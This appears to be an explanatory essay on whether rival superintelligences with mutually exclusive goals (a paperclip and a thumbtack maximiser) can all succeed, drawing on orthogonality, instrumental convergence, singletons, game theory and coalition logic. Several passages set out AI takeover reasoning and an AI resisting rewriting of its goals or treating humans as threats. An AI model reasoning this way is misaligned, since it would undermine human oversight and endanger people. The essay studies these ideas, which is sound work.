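# Can Several Superintelligences with Mutually Exclusive Goals All Succeed? Singleton and Multipolar Futures

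## Superintelligence, final goals and the idea of a singleton

Much of the writing on the long-term future of artificial intelligence concerns what a single superintelligent machine would do with the world. The case of two such machines has been studied less. Suppose that one machine's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips, and another's is to turn as much as possible into thumbtacks. Both are far more capable than any human, but even they cannot make the same piece of steel wholly into both. Each machine might get everything by removing its rival, or nothing if the rival removes it first. It might also get part of the universe, either because the two strike a bargain or because neither can remove the other.

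The paperclip machine is a common example in this literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate how arbitrary a machine's purpose could be. In his example, a careless team of programmers builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. The thumbtack machine adds a rival, which Bostrom's example did not include.

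### What counts as a superintelligence

In the same paper Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including creative scientific work, wise judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves the hardware open, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to be intellects and are worse than a single person at many tasks, as the scientific community is at holding a conversation.

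Superintelligence is defined by comparison with human beings, so the term does not imply that a machine can do everything or that it can beat another superintelligence. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence cannot force a win against a child who plays carefully, because the game is a draw when both sides play correctly. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to thwart any opposition, but that is a prediction about circumstances, not part of the definition.

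In September 2026, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred name for AI of every kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In the philosophical literature, the term keeps its older and much narrower sense.

### Goals and expected utility

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The paperclip machine's final goal is paperclips, and it wants steel only to make them, so it would lose interest in steel as soon as it found a better material.

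To reason about such agents, theorists usually give each one a utility function, a numerical score of how good every possible outcome is for that agent. An action rarely leads to one certain outcome, so the agent weighs the scores by their probabilities. If an action leads to outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is

p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

and the agent takes whichever available action has the highest total. Let the paperclip machine score 1 if it gets all the matter in the universe, 0 if it gets none and 0.5 if it gets half. It can have half for certain, or fight for the whole with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which beats 0.5, so it fights. Change one number, so that half the universe scores 0.9, and the same machine with the same odds takes the half. How far an agent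 will compromise therefore depends on the shape of its utility function as well as on its strength.

In this framework, saying that a machine "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses in this way, whether or not it feels anything.

Expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) adopts it as the field's standard account of instrumental rationality and notes that it allows an agent to have any final goals. But Tarsney doubts a common argument for it, which holds that agents that violate it expose themselves to sure losses, so enough training or competition would weed them out. Researchers also debate whether a very capable AI system must be an agent, with goals in the outside world and plans for reaching them. Tarsney thinks people will probably build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out complex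 plans by itself can replace human labour.

### Why capable agents might want different things

The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that two superintelligences would come to agree by thinking the matter over. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for good plans can serve any end. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many, and a machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without the offer. Bostrom adds that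 even if there are moral facts that move any fully rational being who grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis has limits, some of which Bostrom states. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More important, the thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people will build or how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing among other things that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. The example of the two machines requires only that possibility. Greater intelligence would make the paperclip machine better at making paperclips, but it need not make the machine any more interested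 in thumbtacks.

### Why they might still want the same things

Machines with unrelated final goals can still come into conflict, because the means to those goals overlap. In Bostrom's formulation of this instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, since the paperclip machine can't make paperclips if it no longer exists. Preserving its current final goal is another. If someone rewrites the machine to prefer thumbtacks, fewer paperclips will be made, so the machine has reason to resist the change. Bostrom also lists better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

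Modest goals may not stop an agent from acquiring ever more resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around that planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it really has 32. The benefit of each check soon becomes tiny, but it is enough reason to continue if the agent gives up nothing it cares about by acquiring the resources.

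The thesis suggests that the two machines will want the same matter and energy, and that each will see the other as a threat to its supply. But Bostrom worked out the case for unlimited acquisition mainly for a superintelligence without rivals. He acknowledges in the 2012 paper that the possible presence of other powerful superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands, and that an agent facing competitors of similar power may not find further acquisition worthwhile. A rival can make acquiring resources more urgent, but the attempt can also bring ruinous losses.

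### The dispute over both theses

According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), instrumental convergence has become foundational to writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but it also has critics. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An agent with several goals will not sacrifice all of them to one useful means. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values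 fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

This is a good objection to the inference, but it has little force against the paperclip machine itself, which by stipulation cares only about paperclips. It bears on whether anyone is likely to build such a machine. Thorstad thinks the fear rests partly on an outdated picture in which engineers write a crude goal into the code. He reports telling GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asking whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do when it had real power and something to gain.

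Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues against both theses. Language models learn from human writing, which carries human values along with human knowledge, so they acquire the two together. And a machine that tried to judge every step by one overriding utility function would have too many possibilities to evaluate. Chess alone, with about 30 possible moves a turn and about 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen concludes that a perfect maximiser is physically impossible. That seems right, but an imperfect one may still be very effective. Chess programs examine a minute fraction of those sequences, pursue the single goal of winning, and beat every human player. Two imperfect maximisers could likewise still fight over the universe. The point about language models is stronger, but the orthogonality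 thesis is about every possible way of building AI, not just this one.

Tarsney takes a middle position and makes it precise. A goal is convergent if an agent whose utility function was drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, would more probably than not pursue it. Power passes versions of this test, but Tarsney also proves that no such measure of power ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations one option gives more power over some outcomes and less over others, so we cannot predict the agent's choice without knowing its final goals. The prediction improves when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. A contest between two superintelligences for the whole universe could well be such a situation, provided that one of them has a good chance of winning outright.

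### Singletons

If one machine won outright, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. The term comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

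A victorious paperclip machine would be a singleton, but Bostrom also lists a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton and remain almost unnoticeable in daily life if it only enforced a few background conditions, such as security. A singleton may not even need a government. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can detect and punish violations, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may become universal. If it directs behaviour closely enough to give the whole society coordinated goals, it is a singleton.

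A singleton need not be one mind. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind" and that a singleton could contain many independent minds. The 2005 note compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue quite different aims under one set of laws. All singletons can solve coordination problems across their whole domain, for instance by stopping an arms race that every party would rather avoid.

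Suppose the two machines divide the galaxies between them and set up a joint authority that neither can overthrow and no newcomer can challenge. Both survive and keep their final goals, yet on Bostrom's definition they now live in a singleton. Conversely, the paperclip machine might destroy its rival and still not form a singleton, if an independent power remains within reach. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton while there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations close enough to matter. Whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, as Bostrom's singleton hypothesis holds, is a separate question.

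More broadly, a future is called unipolar if one dominant superintelligence or other power shapes events, and multipolar if several do. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts out multipolar, with two strong competitors only one month behind the leading AI company. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a single company dominated the American race. The newer scenario changes this because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

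### Two kinds of conflict

In a multipolar world, the outcome depends heavily on whether rivals share any interests. In a zero-sum conflict, one side gains whatever the other loses. In this example, the two machines each start with half the universe and can either hold back or attack. Each values every tonne of matter equally, so its share of the universe can represent its utility. The table shows each machine's gain or loss in percentage points, with the paperclip machine's first, assuming that war destroys nothing.

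| | Thumbtack machine holds back | Thumbtack machine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip machine holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, +20 |
| **Paperclip machine attacks** | +20, −20 | 0, 0 |

The two machines' payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so any change that helps one hurts the other by the same amount, and they have nothing to negotiate about.

Now suppose that war burns up matter which either side could have used.

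| | Thumbtack machine holds back | Thumbtack machine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip machine holds back** | 0, 0 | −35, +15 |
| **Paperclip machine attacks** | +15, −35 | −25, −25 |

This conflict is mixed-motive, meaning that the sides have some opposed interests and some shared ones. Each machine would still like the other's half, but both prefer peace to a war in which each loses 25 points. Their final goals are as incompatible as before, and only the losses from fighting have changed. Their shared interest in avoiding war does not guarantee peace. The paperclip machine does better by attacking whether the thumbtack machine holds back (+15 rather than 0) or attacks (−25 rather than −35), and the same is true in reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two machines that reason correctly from this table and cannot commit themselves to peace will both attack.

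The example leaves several questions open. Do goals like these exclude one another entirely, or only when each side insists on having everything? What happens if the two machines cannot both succeed in full? Rational rivals might divide the universe, fight over it or merge into a single agent with a compromise goal, and the first machine to exist might prevent the second from ever appearing. Does incompatibility between goals make a singleton likely, or could several or even many powers keep competing indefinitely? Would people, who are weaker than either machine, be safer with one superintelligence or with several?

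## When goals exclude one another, wholly or in part

The paperclip machine and the thumbtack machine cannot both have the whole universe. Whether their goals otherwise conflict depends on how much each machine needs to achieve its goal.

Suppose for now that goals are all or nothing, so that every possible outcome either achieves a given goal or doesn't. A goal then amounts to a set, whose members are the outcomes that achieve it. If the paperclip machine needs at least 60 percent of all matter, its set contains every division that gives it 60 percent or more. If the thumbtack machine also needs 60 percent, no division belongs to both sets, and the goals are mutually exclusive. If each needs 50 percent, the sets share exactly one division, the even one. If each needs only 40 percent, they share every division from 40–60 to 60–40. In symbols, the goals G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ of n agents are mutually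 exclusive when

G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ = ∅

which says that no outcome belongs to all the sets at once.

Exclusion in this sense is a property of the whole group. Suppose three agents each need 40 percent of some resource. Any two together need 80 percent, so every pair of goals is compatible, but all three together need 120 percent, so the three goals are mutually exclusive. Checking the agents two at a time would not reveal the conflict. A newcomer can also create a conflict where none existed. If each agent needs 1 percent, a hundred can all succeed, but a hundred and one cannot, and their goals don't determine which of them has to go without.

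The definition also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Three agents whose goals exclude one another on one planet may have compatible goals once they can reach a second. An agent that wants infinitely many paperclips in a finite universe can't succeed, so its goal counts as excluding every other goal, even if no other agent stands in its way. Even when a possible outcome would satisfy every agent, they may not reach it, for instance because they don't trust each other.

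### Four sources of exclusion

Goals can exclude one another for at least four reasons, and more resources or distance will remove the conflict in some cases but not others.

Conflict is hardest to remove when an agent's goal refers to its rival. If the thumbtack machine's final goal were simply that the paperclip machine should fail, no outcome could satisfy both. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. This includes general malice, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness, the wish to harm wrongdoers. The paper suggests several ways training might produce spite by accident. For example, if developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, harming the others directly improves an agent's chance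 of selection. Macé and colleagues are unsure how far developers could influence these mechanisms. Giving a purely spiteful agent more resources does not satisfy it, because its goal concerns what the rival has. Distance may put the rival out of reach, which makes peace more likely but leaves the spiteful agent's goal unfulfilled.

The goal of removing a rival strictly excludes the rival's goals only if the rival values its own existence or independence as an end. The thumbtack machine values survival only as a means to making thumbtacks. If the paperclip machine's sole aim were to see its rival gone, the thumbtack machine could in principle shut itself down in exchange for a universe full of thumbtacks, and both would get everything they wanted, though the thumbtack machine would have to trust the paperclip machine to deliver afterwards.

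A goal can also concern a rival's territory without containing any ill will. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding people who fill their own backyards with paperclips. A neighbour who objects has what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a preference about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. Carlsmith contrasts this with competition for unclaimed galaxies, which he compares to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes a similar distinction between values that others directly oppose and values that compete with others only because resources are limited. A machine that wants no thumbtacks to exist anywhere is directly opposed to a rival that makes them, however much spare steel there is. The paperclip machine of the standard example opposes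 thumbtacks only because they use up steel.

Abundance also does little to reconcile positional goals, such as being supreme or having more than anyone else. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. Doubling both collections wouldn't change who has more. Two agents that each want to be the singleton have the same problem, since a singleton by definition has only one agency at the top. Two agents that each want strictly more than the other can never both succeed, but an even split satisfies both if each wants at least as much as the other. Two agents can also be supreme in different places, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, as long as neither cares about being supreme everywhere.

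*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article in Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that a vast increase in resources would still soften contests over status somewhat, because everyone could have a high standard of living even if wealth were very unequal. That is plausible for people, who want comfort as well as rank. But a machine that cared only about rank would gain nothing from the increase, and the article concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

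In other cases the final goals are compatible and the agents conflict only over means. Suppose the paperclip machine wants one galaxy full of paperclips and the thumbtack machine wants a different galaxy full of thumbtacks. Both could succeed, but both start on Earth, where they want the same metal for their first spacecraft, and each may fear that the other will attack before it can leave. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this point about people. An AI content with a few solar systems would give up little by leaving humanity alone, but the most straightforward way to reach those systems would be to extract the Earth's resources. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence.

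More metal would end the dispute over spacecraft but not necessarily the fear, since a rival can turn the extra metal into weapons. Distance can relieve both problems if attacking across it is harder than defending. In his article, Drexler asserts that one side's resources need not threaten another's security, even when the sides are very unequal, but he leaves the argument for later. If that claim is false, satiable agents with nothing to quarrel about may still have good reason to fight.

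Finally, goals can conflict through scarcity alone, when agents have no interest in each other but together need more resources than exist. If most goals benefit from more resources, as Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), such conflicts will be common. When the agents' needs are fixed, enough growth in resources removes the conflict entirely. The three agents that each need 40 percent of the present stock can all succeed once the stock grows by a fifth.

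In a human example of this kind, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving everyone alive a basic income of $40,000 a year from 5 percent of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, or about six doublings. They conclude that in a very rich world, what matters most is that the powerful are not completely indifferent to other people's goals that cost little to satisfy. Whether the powerful devote 0.1 percent or 10 percent of their wealth to such goals may make little difference, but 0 percent would be a disaster. This argument works only for goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. A machine that values each additional tonne of steel as much as the last will never have enough, and a thousandfold increase in supply gives it a thousand times as much to fight over.

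### Half for certain, or an even chance of everything

Most goals can be partly achieved, and agents differ in how much they value partial success. Let x be an agent's share of the resources, from 0 to 1, and compare three agents whose utilities are √x, x and x². All three have a utility of 0 with no resources and 1 with all of them. Each agent can either take half of the resources for certain or accept a gamble with a 50 percent chance of getting everything and a 50 percent chance of getting nothing.

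| Utility of share x | Half for certain | 50% chance of everything | Certain share as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25% |
| x (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| x² (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 71% |

An agent whose utility is the square root of its share of the universe gets most of its satisfaction from the first half, so it strongly prefers a certain half to an even chance of everything. It would even accept a certain quarter, because √0.25 is 0.5, the expected utility of the gamble. An agent with linear utility is indifferent between the certain half and the gamble. An agent with increasing returns, whose utility is the square of its share, prefers the gamble and would need about 71 percent of the universe to give it up. When two such agents face each other with equal chances of winning, no division can satisfy both, because together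 they would need about 142 percent. Two square-root agents need only a quarter each and can divide the remaining half however they like.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent with increasing returns, which values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. With all the available matter M it could build one brain worth M², and with half the matter a brain worth only M²/4, so an even chance of getting all the matter is worth twice as much to it as a certain half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* likewise treats moral views of this shape as very implausible. This is somewhat reassuring about people's considered values, but machines may acquire goals in ways unrelated to moral plausibility.

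Diminishing returns are not quite the same as satiability. The square-root agent always wants more, only less and less urgently, and at a 90 percent share it still lacks about 5 percent of its possible utility. A satiable agent gets almost all the utility it can ever have from a limited amount. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value wealth in this way, using the function

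u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly it has had enough. Utility climbs towards 1 and never passes it. With α at 0.01, consider an AI that has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. With α ten thousand times smaller, the necessary offer is about $3.94 million. A linear AI with the same 50 percent chance of success would need more than half of the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

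The proposed payment is small, but whether an agent with satiable goals would accept it depends on the agent's chance of winning a war. Such an agent compares its probability of getting enough by fighting with its probability of getting enough by keeping the peace, and the size of the prize hardly matters to it. It is easy to buy off when its chance of winning is moderate, but much harder when victory is almost certain. If it were 99 percent sure of winning and 98 percent sure that people would pay it for keeping the peace, no sum would be large enough.

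### Agents with mixed goals

Real agents may have many goals, some satiable and some not. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that a single insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable. A person's desire for air is satiable: a diver who runs short will fight to reach the surface, but nobody hoards oxygen on land. If the same person also wants to keep improving the world without limit, they will always want more. Similarly, an AI might be able to satisfy most of its strange goals with the output of one power station and still have one goal that made it want the rest of the universe.

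The argument correctly describes what such an agent would do with resources it could get without giving anything up, but it is a weaker guide to what the agent would risk. Imagine a machine that gets a utility of 1 from securing a single galaxy, plus up to 0.01 in proportion to its share of the universe. An even chance of the whole universe, with nothing if it loses, is worth 0.5 × 1.01 = 0.505 to this machine, while one galaxy for certain is worth slightly more than 1. The machine would therefore take the galaxy, even though it is insatiable.

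The agent is cautious only while it could lose the galaxy. Once it holds the galaxy securely and can gamble with the surplus alone, only the linear part of its goals affects the decision, so it values half of the surplus and an even chance of all of it equally. A model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how quickly the linear part can come to dominate. People in the model want ordinary comforts, with steeply diminishing returns, and copies of themselves, which they value linearly. Someone with $10,000 spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies. A dictator with $100 trillion also spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies. Such agents might therefore be easy to satisfy only until they grow rich, which gives anyone who wants a settlement a reason to make it early.

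*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of the goals AI systems have that their developers did not intend may take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them creates an adversary for no good reason. One of its conditions, a serious one for an agent with mixed goals, is that satisfying the preference should not risk giving the AI larger ambitions.

The effect of growth is also less simple for agents with diminishing returns than for agents with fixed needs. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two actors who expect their shared resources to grow a thousandfold and who value them logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same. If each starts with half a unit and they split the resulting thousand units evenly, each has 500, a gain of ln(1000), or about 6.9. An actor who grabs 90 percent has 900 and gains about 7.5, which is only 0.6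 more and seems hardly worth a fight.

The strength of this reason depends on what the loser of a fight would keep. If a failed grab leaves the aggressor with its original half unit, it should attempt the grab only when its chance of success is above 92 percent. If the loser still gets 10 percent of the enlarged total, the threshold is 73 percent, the same as if the resources had not grown. Under logarithmic utility, then, abundance discourages a fight only if the fight endangers the abundance. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* does assume that conflict could bring enormous losses. It adds that a person on $100,000 a year would care much less about the difference between $100 million and $200 million than about doubling their present income, although a logarithmic function treats the two as equal. That seems right for people, but there is no particular reason to expect a machine to have the same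 preference.

### Giving up what matters least

The two sides considered so far want the same thing and differ only in how quickly more of it loses value to them. Two sides can often do better than an even split because they care about different parts of what they are dividing. Tomasik illustrates this with two human movements that compete to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will impose the winner's values on the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

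The goals conflict only in part. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic creatures than about termites. The welfarists offer to eliminate 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some of every species, and would also supply lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that cannot suffer, in case some ecologists mainly want the spectacle. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side now gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

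A graph with the ecologists' score on one axis and the welfarists' on the other shows why. In a contest, the two sides' expected scores add up to 100, so they fall on the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), at a point set by the odds of victory. The compromise lies above that line, at (60, 60). If every animal mattered equally to both sides, sparing 40 percent of them would add 40 to the ecologists' score and take 40 from the welfarists', and no arrangement would rise above the line. Tomasik chose the figures to illustrate the point, so they are not evidence of how large such gains usually are. Both sides also gain here because their odds of winning are equal. If the welfarists had a 70 percent chance of winning, their expected score would be 70 from a contest and only 60 from the compromise.

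Such gains are possible without diminishing returns. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser faces a group that wants to run simulations of happy minds. Both value resources linearly, but the maximiser mostly needs planets for their iron and carbon, while the group mostly needs stars for their energy. If each began with half of the stars and half of the planets, they could swap, and ideally each would end up with everything it could use. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other differences that make exchange worthwhile, such as a preference for nearby resources over distant ones or for having things soon. The paperclip machine and the thumbtack machine are poorly placed to gain from such trades because they both want the same steel.

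Differences in moral conviction can make trade possible, just as differences in material needs can. *Moral Trade*, a 2015 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a trade between Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and not about animals at all. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would make the sacrifice for its own sake or adopts the other's view, but both think the exchange makes the world better.

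### Hybrid goods and their limits

Sometimes two agents don't need to divide a resource. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully, even though the best use of them on one view is mostly worthless on the other. Suppose that one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they split the universe equally, the first might fill its half with beings who are blissful but foolish, and the second with beings who are wise but miserable. But they might instead agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If each group considered that society 90 percent as good as its ideal, each would get 90 percent of the value it could get from the whole universe, instead of the 50 percent it would get from an equal split. Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves two views at once a hybrid good.

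A hybrid would help the two machines only if it used little enough steel. Suppose each machine accepts a bent wire with a point on the end as the thing it wants. If this hybrid takes 1.5 times as much steel as a paperclip or a thumbtack, turning the whole universe into hybrids gives each machine two-thirds of its maximum, which is more than the half it would get from dividing the steel. If the hybrid takes twice as much steel, they gain nothing, and if it takes three times as much, both are worse off.

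Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the gains to be small when both goals are linear. An agent with a linear goal wants the greatest possible value from every unit of resources, and the arrangement that provides it is likely to be very specific, so what is close to the best for one agent will rarely be close to the best for another with a different goal. An agent that was nearly satisfied could spare resources for others, but a linear agent loses value with every unit it gives up. They allow that good hybrids between linear goals are possible, though unlikely, and nobody has surveyed possible goals to find out how common such hybrids are.

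Superficially similar goals can leave less room for trade. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Similarly, the paperclip and thumbtack machines have little to offer each other because both aim to make small steel stationery.

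Even a perfect hybrid has limited value to two linear agents. Each could otherwise have half of the resources to itself, so a hybrid can at most double what each achieves. Forethought's later paper points out that a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, and such a good probably doesn't exist. The paper finds more promise in goods that every agent values a little in addition to its private aims. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all switch from copies to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

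The same calculation is far less encouraging with only two equal agents. Each can spend its half of the universe on its private aim and score 0.5. If both devote everything to the shared good, each scores whatever a universe full of that good is worth to it, so both gain only if the shared good is worth more than half as much as the private one. With n equal agents the threshold falls to 1/n. A small shared interest can therefore greatly improve the outcome for a large group while making no difference to two rivals. If the paperclip and thumbtack machines share no interest at all, adding more agents would not help them either. A large group also has to prevent its members from leaving the contributions to others, which the paper describes as surprisingly difficult even with very advanced technology.

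### What counts as achieving an aim

When goals can be partly achieved, "both sides achieved their aims" can mean several things. Full success means an agent gets its best possible outcome. Measuring partial success requires a scale, and a utility function has no natural one, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the agent's choices. On the usual scale, getting nothing scores 0 and getting everything scores 1. A score of 0.9 then means 90 percent success, although an agent can score below 0 if a rival can leave it worse off than having nothing.

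Choosing a level of success turns a graded goal back into a set of outcomes. The set for 90 percent success contains every outcome that scores at least 0.9, and the same test for mutual exclusion applies. Two linear agents that want the same matter can both reach at most 50 percent. Two square-root agents can both reach 71 percent, but not 90 percent, because each would need 81 percent of the resources. Two agents with increasing returns of x² can both reach at most 25 percent. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists can both reach at least 60 percent. So the same pair of goals may be mutually exclusive at one level of success and compatible at a lower one.

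Everyone can get nearly all they want when at most one of the goals is linear and the others take few resources to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind and another that wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets almost everything it wanted, though the second falls one galaxy short of full success. Goals that are this easy to satisfy may be uncommon. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy nearly in full, and on a linear view, doing so requires almost all the available resources.

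Two linear rivals can hope at best for proportionate success, in which each gets a share that matches its power or its chance of winning. A paperclip machine that had an even chance of victory and accepts half of the universe does as well as it could have expected to by fighting, and better if the war would have destroyed anything. But it still loses half of the paperclips that could have existed. In the claim that rivals with mutually exclusive goals cannot all succeed, success means achieving that maximum, not just matching the expected result of a fight.

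## Why rivals with incompatible goals cannot all succeed

By the definition of mutually exclusive goals, the paperclip machine and the thumbtack machine will not both get the whole universe. The claim that they cannot both have the power to take it is separate and needs a short proof. This second claim matters more to anyone who thinks of a superintelligence as a machine that always achieves its goals.

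### The argument about outcomes

Let P be the set of outcomes in which the paperclip machine fully achieves its goal, and T the set in which the thumbtack machine does. The outcome version of the argument is:

1. The paperclip machine succeeds only if the actual outcome belongs to P.
2. The thumbtack machine succeeds only if the actual outcome belongs to T.
3. Exactly one of the possible outcomes comes about.
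4. No possible outcome belongs to both P and T.
5. Therefore, the two machines do not both succeed.

Premise 4 is the definition of mutually exclusive goals, so anyone who accepts the description of the case also accepts the conclusion. The premises don't depend on intelligence or strength, so the argument applies equally to two children who each want all of the same cake. It also works for partial success, if P and T contain the outcomes that reach some chosen level of success.

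When more than two agents have goals that cannot all be achieved together, it follows only that at least one agent fails. If three agents each need 40 percent of a resource, two can still succeed. Limiting success to at most one agent requires every pair of goals to conflict, as when each agent needs more than half of the resource.

The same reasoning applies when nobody knows who will win. The probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up to at most 100 percent. If the paperclip machine has a 70 percent chance of full success, the thumbtack machine has at most a 30 percent chance, and less if both might fail. If both machines expect to win, at least one is overconfident.

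### What it means to be able to force a result

Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) introduced coalition logic, a formal language for describing what groups of agents can guarantee. A coalition is any group of agents, and a single agent counts as a group of one. A coalition can force a result if its members have some combination of actions that brings the result about whatever everyone else does. Wang (2026), in *Value Coalition Logic*, writes this as [C]φ, where C is the coalition and φ is the result:

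[C]φ is true if C has an action that guarantees φ whatever the agents outside C do.

The coalition needs a single action that works against every response the rival could make. A good answer to each of the rival's moves is not enough if the coalition has to know the move before it can choose the answer.

Suppose an asteroid contains metal that both machines want. Each can send a fleet or stay away, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. A fleet that arrives alone takes the metal, but if both machines send fleets, the fighting destroys the asteroid. The table, which has the same structure as one of Wang's examples, shows who gets the metal in each case.

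| | Thumbtack machine stays away | Thumbtack machine sends a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip machine sends a fleet** | Paperclip machine | Nobody |
| **Paperclip machine stays away** | Nobody | Thumbtack machine |

By sending its fleet, the paperclip machine can keep the thumbtack machine from getting the metal. But it can't guarantee that it gets the metal itself, because the thumbtack machine may send a fleet too. The thumbtack machine can block the paperclip machine in the same way, and if both send fleets, neither gets the metal.

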